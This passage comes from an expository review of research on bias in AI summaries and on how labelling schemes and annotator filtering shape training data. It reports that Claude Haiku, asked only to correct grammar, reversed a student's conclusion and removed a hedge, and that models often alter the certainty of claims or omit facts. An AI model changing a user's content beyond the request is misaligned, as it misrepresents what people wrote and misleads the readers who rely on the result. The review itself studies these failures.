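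Two of the questions drew 1,000 new opinions each, and the writers were asked whether they thought most Americans would disagree with them. Every model's summaries scored lower, on average, at capturing the opinions of people who expected most Americans to disagree. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap reached 0.08 for a question about tariffs and was about 0.02 for one about how AI changes people's lives. These differences are small, but the best and worst of the 18 models were only 0.07 apart in overall quality. The scores come from the trained model, not directly from people.

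The researchers then used software to pick out opinions that were unusual in content, and found average gaps of 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. When they picked people at random instead, the gap almost disappeared. The groups identified by the two methods overlapped by less than 10%. One person who wanted more data on tariffs felt outnumbered, although many others had written something similar. Another, who thought tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race, didn't feel unusual. A council that promised minorities a place in its summary would have to decide which of these people to count as minorities.

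Such a gap is not necessarily a mistake. A summary that gave each opinion space in proportion to how many people held it would also cover a rare opinion less fully than a common one. The researchers call the gap a bias because they think a summary for policy makers should represent the full range of views, which is a reasonable aim but not the only one.

Speaking order is a much worse reason for leaving someone out. Cunningham and his co-authors asked five models to summarise 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches in total. To measure how well each speaker was represented, they had another model reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and compared the result with the original speech. Three human experts checked a sample of these reconstructions and judged 96% of them correct.

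The two Claude models represented early speakers best. Two smaller models, Google's Gemma 3 and Microsoft's Phi-4, favoured late speakers and left out many in the middle. The effect was much weaker in OpenAI's GPT-5. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change this pattern. The models did better when they summarised each speech separately, by issue, position, argument and proposal, before combining the results.

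Speakers of less widely used languages also fared worse, even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations. Some of the loss may have happened in translation.

The Claude models also covered speakers from left-of-centre parties more fully than others, and so did Phi-4 once the new procedure had reduced the effect of speaking order. Cunningham and colleagues found that this advantage came from including more of what these speakers said, not from misrepresenting their opponents, so checking each sentence of a summary against the record would not reveal it. The analysis adjusted for speaking order but not for the content of the speeches. A speech with three concrete proposals gives a summariser more to keep than a general appeal does, so the result doesn't show that the models preferred left-wing politics.

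Under the study's standard, a summary is fair if it represents every speaker equally accurately. This gives each party space roughly in proportion to its number of speakers, so a large party with forty speakers gets about ten times as much as a small one with four. Someone who thinks each party deserves a guaranteed place would still object.

### Which facts about a person

Social workers' notes on one elderly person can cover decades, and a manager deciding how much care to provide may read only a summary. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether the person's gender changes what a model keeps in that summary. He took 617 descriptions of older people's needs from the records of a London local authority and made a second version of each with the gender swapped, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and nothing else of substance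 changed. He left out descriptions where a swap would not make sense, such as those that included a history of mastectomy. Four models then summarised both versions at several lengths.

Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, showed no significant differences between men and women on any of Rickman's measures, but Google's Gemma, also released in 2024, showed many. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. Its summary for one man listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while its summary for a woman with the same notes mentioned "subsequent health complications". In another pair, it described the man as having a "complex medical history" and the woman as independent "despite her limitations".

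Almost none of this came from the models making things up. Rickman searched the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, across all the models, where a summary mentioned a condition that wasn't in the notes. Gemma mostly left things out or described them more vaguely. A manager who checked a woman's summary against her file would probably find support for every sentence, and would see the pattern only by comparing it with a summary of the same file with the woman changed to a man.

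The overall difference was modest, with Gemma using about 5% more physical-health words for men. The study used small versions of Gemma and Llama 3 that are now old, and Rickman notes that another study found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content. He also used Llama 3 to prepare the texts, which might have affected its performance. The study shows how women could lose out, but it did not follow anyone's care to see whether any did.

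Llama 3 treated men and women alike, but it would also have passed the test if it had left out everyone's falls.

Summarising can change a text's tone as well as its content. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) used a model to classify texts as positive, neutral or negative before and after summarising. The classification changed for 14.5–34.5% of product reviews and 21.9–26.2% of news interviews, depending on which model wrote the summary. Most changes were to or from neutral, and few were between positive and negative. The models tested, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3, are now several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems.

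### Do readers follow?

A slanted summary might do little harm if readers could see the sources and corrected for the slant. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* with 2,004 US adults, having registered their main hypotheses in advance. Each participant saw a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food, with four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. Some pages also had a 100-word AI summary that drew only on those results but covered only the benefits or only the harms.

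The summaries moved people's attitudes towards the side they presented. Compared with seeing no summary, seeing a summary of benefits shifted attitudes by 0.25 standard deviations and seeing a summary of harms shifted them by 0.27, or about 0.4 points on a six-point scale. These effects are small by the usual conventions, but the summaries contained only information that was already on the page.

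The effects on people's intentions and policy support were weaker. Summaries of harms shifted intentions by 0.21 standard deviations and policy support by 0.23, while summaries of benefits had no significant effect on either. Placing the summary at the top of the page instead of in the middle strengthened its effect on attitudes, but the increase was significant only for summaries of harms. Summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the topic.

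Xu and colleagues deliberately made their summaries one-sided, so the experiment shows what effect selection can have, but not how often real search engines select this way. Participants couldn't click on the results, and they answered the questions right after reading the summaries. Someone who spent an evening reading about raw milk might be harder to persuade.

The wording of a single claim can also matter. In *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), 432 people and two AI models rated scientific conclusions such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Compared with most scientists, people without a postgraduate degree thought such unqualified claims were more credible and applied more widely. ChatGPT and DeepSeek rated them higher still, although the researchers had predicted that lay readers would give the highest ratings.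 When a model replaces "reduced risk in this trial" with "reduces risk", a lay reader may therefore understand a broader claim than a scientist would have meant by the same words.

### Which of these are mistakes?

The first section's test was whether two people who agreed on the facts but cared about different things would do a step differently. That test separates these findings fairly well. Nobody's priorities would justify ignoring a member of parliament for speaking in the middle of a debate, or calling a man disabled but omitting the word for a woman with the same notes. It is also a mistake if a doctor asks for a paraphrase and the model turns a possible cause into a definite one. Better methods can reduce such errors without anyone having to decide what matters.

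How to divide space between the ninety residents and the ten is a value judgment, and so is much of the choice of what to include in a care summary. A manager with a limited budget wants to know about falls and medication. The person in the notes might prefer a summary that also mentions her singing and her visitors, and no fact about the file would prove either of them wrong.

The strength of a claim falls between the two. A model that changes it unasked has made an error, but people who want to reduce these errors still have to decide which matter most. Belem and colleagues count a rise in certainty and a fall as one distortion each, but the two may not be equally bad for a hospital. Overstating a diagnosis could lead to unnecessary treatment, while understating it could delay treatment the patient needs. An engineer choosing between a model that usually overstates and one that usually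 understates is weighing two kinds of error, just as someone setting a filter's threshold does.

Human summarisers distort things too. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which media coverage inflated around 30% of scientific findings. In the study by Peters and Chin-Yee, 108 of the 200 abstracts had broad conclusions before any model summarised them. It would be unfair to compare AI summaries with those of a perfect human summariser, and a council with 3,000 comments and no staff to read them may be choosing between an AI summary and none.

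But some people summarise much more faithfully than others. Expert summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch* were not significantly more likely to contain broad conclusions than the articles they covered. Belem and colleagues found that certainty had changed in 23.9% of cases in news texts written by people about the same scientific findings, compared with 44.3–75.3% for the models. They caution that this is not a controlled comparison, because the journalists had their own aims and may have had other information. A press office promoting a product might do worse than either.

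People's changes may also vary more than models' changes. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared students' revisions of their own essays about self-driving cars with three AI models' revisions of the same essays. The students made smaller changes, which took their essays in different directions. The models made larger changes that moved the essays in much the same direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks and that "perhaps America is not ready". In its grammar edit, Claude Haiku changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and it dropped the "perhaps".

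If the same is true of summaries, a reader who compares several people's versions might notice what each one left out, while several AI versions might all omit the same thing. This is only a possibility, because Abdulhai and colleagues studied the editing of essays. It is also unclear how people would do in the repeated-paraphrase test. Belem and colleagues propose running it with human writers, telling one group to preserve only the meaning and another to preserve the certainty as well.

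## How do the categories and questions in a labelling scheme shape the labels?

An annotator usually has to choose from answers that someone else wrote, so an opinion that matches none of them isn't recorded. One annotator may think a comment is cruel but true, and another may think it's the sort of insult that friends trade. If the only options are "hateful" and "not hateful", the dataset will show only which of the two each annotator chose.

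### Building a labelling scheme

A company that wants to train a classifier to find hate speech on its forum first has to decide what hate speech is. *Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) lists five things that a definition should either settle or deliberately leave open: which groups can be targets, whether socially dominant groups count, who is speaking, how the abuse relates to the group, and what it might lead to. Countries settle these differently. Belgian law, for example, covers groups defined by their language, while Dutch law does not. The company could count all abuse of dominant groups, none of it, or only the worst of it, such as calls for violence. Someone who cares most about civility would probably count it all, while someone who cares most about protecting minorities might not.

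The company then divides the subject into categories. In 2017 Thomas Davidson and colleagues published a set of about 25,000 tweets that several later studies reused. Their annotators could label a tweet "hate speech" or "offensive language", but not both. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, thought this too restrictive and let annotators choose both. If the forum bans people for hate speech but only hides offensive posts, an annotator who thinks a post is both but can choose only one label is also choosing the penalty, perhaps without knowing it.

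A scheme can also ask several questions about each item instead of relying on a single label. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses a collection of 50,070 comments, and annotators answered ten questions about each comment, on matters ranging from respect to genocide. This records much more about each comment, but somebody still has to decide where on that range hate speech begins.

Kern and colleagues defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a group or aims to humiliate or insult its members, and offensive language as highly offensive language that "does not meet the requirements of hate speech". Read strictly, these definitions make the two categories mutually exclusive, at least for any one phrase, although the tutorial told annotators that a tweet could contain both.

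According to *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023), the guidelines for individual cases come after the categories are final, so a rule for a hard case can only assign it to an existing category. One of the tutorial's hard cases was a tweet asking why nobody was boycotting an American football team whose name was a slur for Native Americans. The researchers told annotators to label it offensive but not hateful, because it used a hateful term to make an anti-racist point. A filter that removed offensive tweets would delete this complaint about racism along with insults.

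Finally, whoever designs the screen decides whether annotators may say that they aren't sure. Suppose ten people read a comment. Four think it's toxic, three think it's harmless, and three think either answer is reasonable. If everyone must answer yes or no, between four and seven will say it's toxic. If a comment is labelled toxic when at least half say yes, the label depends on how the three undecided people happen to choose.

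Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compare this forced choice with letting people select every answer they find reasonable. They used toxicity ratings to choose among five AI models that could replace human raters. By their measure, the model they chose using the usual forced-choice method performed 34% worse than the one they chose by allowing for several reasonable answers.

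An "unsure" option needs a definition too. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) added "Unsure" to "Male" and "Female" when they labelled people in photographs. "Unsure" covered both unclear pictures and people with diverse gender expression, so readers can't tell from the label alone whether the photo was blurred or the person looked androgynous.

### Asking about the facts or about the rule

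After a company settles its categories, it still has to decide what to ask labellers about them. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested two ways of asking that ought to give the same result. They wrote four rules, each forbidding three features, and an item with any of the three broke the rule. For each rule they collected 2,000 photos or comments, and 20 people labelled each item under each way of asking.

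One group answered yes-or-no factual questions, such as whether a dog was large, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted any yes as a violation. These answers are descriptive labels. The other group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their verdict. These verdicts are normative labels because they answer an evaluative question.

The factual questions produced more violations in all four settings:

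| Setting | Forbidden features | Extra violations from factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes for an office or school | a lot of bare skin; text or images; short shorts or a short skirt | under 8 points |
| School meals | high sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15–20 points |
| Dogs in a block of flats | large; badly groomed; aggressive-looking | 15–20 points |
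| Forum comments | negative remarks about characteristics such as race; threats; obscene language | under 8 points |

A gap of 15 points means that if 40% of people said a meal broke the rule when asked directly, about 55% gave factual answers that implied it did. These averages let gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Ignoring direction, the typical gap was about 10 points for clothes and comments and 20 for meals and dogs. The difference was statistically significant for 37.8% of meals but only 3.5% of comments. It was significant for 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about most.

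Part of the gap may come from combining three answers. Suppose 20% of people report each feature when asked about facts and 15% do when they have read the rule. If the features are independent, 49% of the first group and 39% of the second report at least one of the three, so a five-point difference per feature becomes a ten-point difference. But combining the answers can't explain the whole effect, because for 11 of the 12 features, people who had read the rule were less likely to report the feature.

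The people who gave direct verdicts may have differed because they had more information, since a skirt can be short for an office and ordinary at a party. To test this, the team asked a third group the factual questions and also told them the purpose, such as finding dogs suited to small indoor spaces. The gap with the direct verdicts remained significant in every setting. The added context made no significant difference to the factual answers for meals and dogs. For comments, it increased the share of items with a significant gap from about 4% to 10%.

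The team then trained classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against the verdicts of people who had read the rule. Classifiers trained on the factual answers were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items. The loss in accuracy was about as large as the loss from adding 20–40% label noise to the training data or removing 50–95% of it. For comments, switching a small model to direct verdicts raised accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the factual answers and using a larger model raised it by only 2.1%. The comment results varied a lot between training runs, and all these models are old, so the exact effect sizes may not carry over to current systems.

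These tests count the direct verdicts as correct, which makes sense if the goal is to reproduce the judgments people would make. But Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether people should judge first and give reasons afterwards, or establish the facts and then apply the rule. Whoever chooses the question also decides how lenient the system will be. A health inspector might prefer the second method because it leaves less room to go easy on a school with a friendly cook.

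### Why people were more lenient

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people weigh the errors differently in the two tasks. Wrongly calling a dog large only misdescribes it, but wrongly saying that it breaks the rule may harm its owner. The threshold formula from Rudner's argument shows how this could change the label. An annotator who is 60% sure that a dog is large will say yes if the two errors are equally bad, because the threshold is then 0.5. If a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation, the threshold rises to 2/3, and the same annotator will say no.

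The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not measure how bad people thought each error was. If harm to a person were the main reason, one might expect the largest gaps for clothes and comments, where the verdict applies to whoever wore or wrote them, but the gaps were largest for meals and dogs. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the settings also differed in how ambiguous their features were, and losing a flat over a dog is a serious harm.

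The researchers ruled out some alternative explanations. Asking whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it violated it made no significant difference, and neither did asking for the reasons before the verdict. But all the participants lived in the United States or Canada and took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The rules were invented, so nobody faced a real penalty. The researchers also chose items that arguably had at least one forbidden feature, so the gap might be smaller in an ordinary collection of photos.

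### Whose view the annotator gives

A labelling scheme can ask annotators for their own opinions or tell them to apply someone else's. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call the first approach descriptive and the second prescriptive. A researcher studying what different people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues argue that the labels in most earlier datasets neither captured people's different beliefs nor consistently reflected one belief.

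Three groups of 20 annotators labelled the same 200 tweets. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" using detailed guidelines, and the third answered the same question as the second using only a short definition.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
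| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In the first group, people who labelled at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 67% of the time, so 73.9% is only slightly better than chance. Annotators given the short definition agreed no more than those asked for their opinions, and the disagreements in both groups were about much the same tweets. A company that defines hate speech in one sentence may therefore be collecting its annotators' opinions while thinking it has set a policy.

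High agreement shows that annotators applied the guidelines consistently, but people can apply bad guidelines consistently too. Röttger and colleagues add that no guidelines cover every case, so annotators will always need to use some of their own judgment. Who should make those judgments, and how to combine labels when annotators disagree, are questions more about the annotators than about the scheme.

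Balagopalan and colleagues regard both of these approaches as descriptive in their own sense of the word. Each asks whether a post is hateful, which they treat as a factual question with a subjective answer, and neither asks whether the post breaks a rule. The guidelines change whose idea of hatefulness the annotator applies, but not the kind of question. Putting the two distinctions together gives four possible questions:

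| | Annotator's own view | Company's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Is the feature present? | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? |
| Is there a violation? | Should the forum remove this post? | Does this post break the forum's rule? |

The two questions in the right-hand column are similar. An annotator who assumes the forum removes whatever meets the criteria may already be giving the writer the benefit of the doubt. Testing this would require keeping the detailed guidelines the same and changing only the final question, which neither study did.

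### The same definitions on five screens

Even the layout of a labelling task can change the labels. An annotation instrument is everything used to elicit a label, including the wording and order of the questions and the screen layout. Kern and colleagues built five versions of one instrument, with the same definitions and examples, and randomly assigned 917 people in the United States to them. They used each version to collect three sets of labels for the same 3,000 tweets.

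| Order of the questions | Offensive | Hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Hate, then offence, for each tweet | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Offence, then hate, for each tweet | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate for all tweets, then offence for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offence for all tweets, then hate for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The highest share of hateful labels was a quarter larger than the lowest. The single screen, which Kern and colleagues suspect is the most common design because it needs the fewest clicks, produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Annotators may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing both options together may have made them too particular about the difference. In the last two versions, annotators saw up to 50 tweets twice and may have grown tired. The experiment can't separate these explanations, partly because it had no single-screen version with the options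 in reverse order.

The researchers used BERT, a language model from 2018, to train a separate set of models on each version's labels. Overall accuracy hardly differed, with scores of 0.77–0.80 for offensive language and 0.68–0.70 for hate speech, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The models differed more in which tweets they flagged. Agreement between models from different versions was 0.68–0.90 for offensive language and 0.75–0.84 for hate speech, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A team that compared only accuracy scores could easily conclude that the layout made no difference, even though a particular tweet might be flagged under one layout and not under another.

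In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) gave the same tweets to AI annotators, and the design of the task changed the results even more.

Probably nobody has a moral preference for asking about hate first. In Ward's terms, the choice of layout affects something people value, although no value motivated it. But once a team knows that annotators find the least hate speech with the cheapest layout, continuing to use it means accepting more missed abuse in return for lower costs.

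### Instructions from the client

Annotators often have little say in the categories and questions they are given. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang spent several weeks in 2019 at two annotation companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and held 24 interviews with people in the industry. A client of the Sofia company wanted labels for faces in what looked like private phone pictures, for a facial recognition product. In an email, the client told annotators to mark each face as male or female, place it in an age group and choose an ethnicity from Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. The list had no separate entry for people from the Middle East, although the annotators were refugees and migrants from there.

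The annotators said the task was easy. The annotator who managed the project pointed to the skin around a woman's eyes to show that her age was obvious, and said nobody had asked him any questions about the labels. The company's founder said that when in doubt they asked the client, and "we usually obey everything that they say". A language barrier in several of the Sofia interviews may have made it harder for annotators to express doubts to the researchers as well as to their managers.

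At the Buenos Aires company, a prospective client sent video of a petrol station and asked the team to choose its own categories and count the vehicles. The team began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category. Although they were free to choose, they tried to guess what the client would want. A client who only needed to know how long the queues were could ignore the difference between a car and an SUV, but a client who sold fuel might need that distinction.

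Miceli and colleagues conclude that blaming biased labels on individual annotators overlooks the people who write the instructions. Smart and colleagues note that annotators seldom have a way to challenge the labels they must apply. Yet annotators at both companies said that clear instructions made their work easier. Miceli and colleagues worry about undocumented standards that serve only profit, not about standardisation in itself.

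### ImageNet's categories for people

A project can also inherit its categories from a source built for another purpose. ImageNet is a collection of 14 million photographs that researchers began in 2009 to teach computers to recognise objects. They took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words that Princeton psychologists and linguists had been building since 1985. They searched the web for pictures of each category and paid people on Mechanical Turk to confirm the matches. A worker saw one category, such as "Burmese cat", and clicked on every picture that showed it. The interface gave workers no way to object that a category made no sense for pictures.

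That was a small problem for cats, but ImageNet also had 2,832 categories for people. The team had deleted those that WordNet's definitions marked as offensive, but some slurs were not marked. Other categories described things that a photograph can't show. Yang and colleagues ask, for example, how anyone could tell from a picture that a person is a philanthropist. The pictures for "Bahamian" mostly showed people in traditional costume, because search engines returned the most distinctive images and workers agreed on those most easily.

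Twelve graduate students judged 1,593 of the categories unsafe, either as offensive or as sensitive, such as "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist". Online workers then rated from 1 to 5 how easily each remaining word brought an image to mind. Yang and colleagues recommended keeping only the 158 categories that scored at least 4. These included "rock star" and "cashier" but not "vegetarian". "Daughter" scored 5, though nothing in a photograph shows that a woman is a daughter. The researchers admitted this flaw and said others could change the cut-off.

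The team had stopped offering the full collection for download in January 2019 and released a version without the rejected categories in 2021. A notice from ImageNet (2021) says that 2,702 categories were removed, although the earlier figures imply 2,674. The removal did not affect the 1,000 categories in the popular ImageNet contest, only three of which described people.

Removing categories from the official copy of ImageNet had little effect on what people used. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, looked at 65 publicly shared models trained on versions of the full collection. Twenty came after the new release, but only one of those used it. Google and Microsoft had their own copies, and other developers used the 2011 version, which the ImageNet website no longer offered.

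Luccioni and Crawford also object to the categories that remain, such as "stranger" and "friend", which describe relationships that no photograph of one person can show. They reject any assigning of identities to people from pictures. Yang and colleagues stress that a "safe" word is only one that isn't offensive as a label, and that applying it to someone may still be unethical, but they think some uses could be justified, such as spotting swimmers for safety monitoring. The disagreement seems narrower than it first looks, because most of the labels Luccioni and Crawford object to describe who a person is rather than what the person is visibly doing, as "swimmer" does.

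### When is it fair to impose categories?

Annotators should not always choose their own categories. If a company's forum bans some insults, its users can reasonably expect the same treatment whichever annotator helped to train the filter. Röttger and colleagues argue that written guidelines also create accountability, because people can read the policy and challenge it. On this view, imposing categories on annotators is legitimate when the policy is public and someone is accountable for it. An annotator who quietly applied a different policy would be harder to hold to account than the company.

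This is a good argument for imposed categories, but it doesn't apply to all of them. The face-labelling client sent its list of ethnicities in a private email, and the people in the photographs had no obvious way to learn of it. ImageNet did better. Its categories were public, so outsiders could criticise them, and a named team responded, though a decade after the project began. Social media companies publish rules for their users, but their instructions to moderators can be far more detailed. Röttger and colleagues mention 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook moderators that became public in 2021 through a whistleblower.

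Accountability also requires linking each label to the policy. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually don't record which guideline they relied on, so someone who disputes a label can't tell which rule to challenge. Recording the guideline takes more time, but Balagopalan and colleagues' annotators did something similar when they marked the features they based each verdict on.

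Even a public policy may not settle what the labels will be. Balagopalan and colleagues used the same dress code whether people judged outfits against it directly or answered factual questions that a computer then turned into verdicts. A school that published the code would also need to tell pupils which method it used, because more of them would be judged to have broken the code under one method than under the other.

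## Which annotators and which disagreements are treated as noise?

Annotators usually disagree, but many training methods need one label per item, so teams drop some annotators and combine the answers of the rest. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) describes a similar clean-up of people's ratings of explanations for a computer model's predictions. The researchers excluded participants who failed more than one attention check or gave every explanation the same score. They also deleted the explanations whose scores varied most between participants, leaving 718.

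These exclusions rest on different assumptions. An attention check, such as an instruction to pick the third option, has a right answer whether or not the main task does. Rejecting people who always give the same score assumes only that the items differ. Deleting the explanations people disagreed about assumes more, because it treats disagreement as a defect in the item. The researchers deleted them while describing the task as subjective, and their later experiments left out the cases that divided people most.

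Teams also calculate agreement statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which is similar to the Fleiss' kappa that Röttger and colleagues used but compares only two annotators. It is the rate at which they agree minus the rate at which they would agree by chance if each kept using the labels at their usual rates, divided by the largest value that difference could have. Two annotators who each call 20% of comments toxic would agree on 68% of comments by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is 16/32, or 0.5. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) gives a kappa of 0.27 for GoEmotions, a dataset of emotion labels, and 0.46 for HateXplain, a dataset of hate speech, which count as low and moderate by a common convention. Two careful annotators with different views on swearing can have the same kappa as two careless ones, so reading a low kappa as a sign of bad labels assumes that good annotators would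 agree.

Majority vote works well when there is one right answer. If five annotators are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 84% of the time. If there is no right answer, the vote shows only what most of the hired annotators think. The team then stores a single label, so later users of the data can't tell a 3–2 split from a unanimous vote.

### How the pool decides the label

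Suppose 80% of a company's annotators belong to group X and 20% to group Y, and that 20% of X and 90% of Y call a certain comment toxic. The share of the whole pool that calls it toxic is

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 90% = 34%,

so the stored label is "not toxic". If the company gives the two groups equal weight, the share is

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 90% = 55%,

and the label is "toxic". No annotator changed their mind. The label flips once Y's weight passes 3/7, or about 43%.

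As with the council's summary of residents' views, the choice of weights depends on whether the company wants to know what a typical forum member thinks or whom the comment hurts. The pool may not suit either purpose, since it consists of whoever took the job. Chance also affects the label. If the company asks only five annotators, drawn at random from this pool, most of them will call the comment "toxic" about 22% of the time.

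### Does real disagreement follow a pattern?

Some disagreements between annotators correlate with their beliefs, which random errors would not. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts and then asked about their attitudes. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. People who thought hate speech does serious harm rated the same posts as more racist, with a correlation of 0.53. Racist beliefs were much more weakly linked to harsher ratings of African American English, described in the first section. Their correlation with rating posts in that dialect as racist was only 0.09, and Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found those posts.

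A team can have good reason to reject a label even when it expresses the annotator's stable belief. For example, someone who denies that racial inequality exists may sincerely see nothing wrong with an anti-Black post. The team makes a value judgment whether it keeps or discards that person's rating, but it doesn't admit this if it discards the rating as noise.

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, far more raters per item than usual. In these conversations, users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers rejected 19 raters for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 still disagreed often. The racial group that agreed most among themselves was Latine raters by one statistic and white raters by two others. The researchers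 acknowledged that they needed better ways to tell sincere disagreement from error.

Group membership explains only some of this disagreement. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that raters' demographics were only weakly related to their answers in DICES, but strongly related in a large toxicity dataset, where age mattered most. Members of a targeted group are also not always stricter than outsiders. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders gave lower toxicity ratings than members to posts about Asian people, but higher ratings to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. A company that gave more weight to targeted groups' ratings would therefore make its filter stricter on posts about some groups and more lenient on posts about others.

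### Screening out the dissenters

Companies can also lose a minority's views before any vote. Suppose the pool of X and Y splits the same way on every comment, and the company ranks annotators by how often they agree with the others. A typical member of X agrees with 60% of the pool and a typical member of Y with 37%. Someone who clicks "not toxic" every time without reading agrees with 66%. If the company removes the lowest-ranked annotators, it will remove members of Y long before it removes the person who doesn't read the comments.

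Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, found a similar problem in real data. They tested Cohen's kappa and two other ways of scoring annotators on DICES and on a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers. Both datasets record which people the original researchers judged to be spammers, meaning people who answered without properly doing the task. Screening by these scores often removed people who merely disagreed. It worked best when it removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4%, and beyond 5% the average label drifted away from that of the genuine annotators. In DICES, 4% is about five people, far fewer than the 19 supposed spammers. In the survey, no method separated spammers from genuine annotators more accurately than keeping everyone.

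Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and the ones who stood out tended to repeat one answer instead of clicking at random. The finding about repeated answers is partly circular for DICES, since giving every conversation the same label was one of the reasons for rejecting a rater. The results still support the advice of Fleisig and colleagues to also use other evidence, such as response times and answers to questions with known answers.

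### Answers that express no view

Keeping every answer is also a choice, and it can be a bad one. In a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often rate things they have no opinion about. One annotator was shown the same exchange three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. In the exchange, a user typed "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. Keeping all three scores out of respect for different perspectives would probably preserve views that nobody held.

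The paper places answers on a spectrum from non-attitudes, which express no view, to genuine preferences, which stay much the same over time and across different wordings. Between them are constructed preferences, which people form on the spot and which reveal a little about what they value. For example, one annotator rated a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The paper also describes measurement artifacts, such as a score of 91 for a reply that only repeated the user's words.

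To tell these apart, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators the same item again later, rewording it, changing the order of the options and comparing their answers on related items. These tests check each annotator's consistency, so a member of Y who calls the same comment toxic every time would pass, even if most of the pool disagreed. That makes the tests much fairer to minorities than screening by agreement with others. But they can't detect that two people understand "helpful" differently if each applies their own meaning consistently. The simplest test, repeating 5% of the items, adds $250 to a $5,000 project by the paper's estimate.

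The researchers examined 44 cases in which the same person had scored the same exchange on two occasions and the scores differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference that had not yet settled. These classifications were their own judgments and covered only inconsistent answers, so the figures do not show how common non-attitudes are.

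In *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset of people's ratings of how harmful it would be to answer various prompts, filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The exact figure is hard to check because an appendix gives the flips as counts without relating them to the percentage. It lists 17 flipped prompts when only the more consistent half of annotators voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did.

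Ghafouri and colleagues also defined inconsistency differently, as how much each person's ratings varied across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. By this measure, someone who thinks it harmless to ask how a school records grades but dangerous to ask for pupils' personal details would look less consistent than someone who rated both 80 out of 100. The filter may therefore have removed some people for drawing such distinctions. The more consistent half also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful, so the filter made the labels stricter and perhaps less noisy. The paper leaves open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

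There is also evidence that these ratings contain more than noise. *PluriHarms* reports that predictions tailored to each person were significantly more accurate than predictions based on the consensus, which would be hard to explain if people departed from the consensus at random. There is strong reason to check whether an answer expresses a view, but the 18.6% figure is weak evidence that the people filtered out had no view.

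### Alternatives to a majority vote

Teams have several alternatives to a majority vote. The table applies four of them to the comment X and Y disagreed about.

| Method | Result for the comment | What someone still has to decide |
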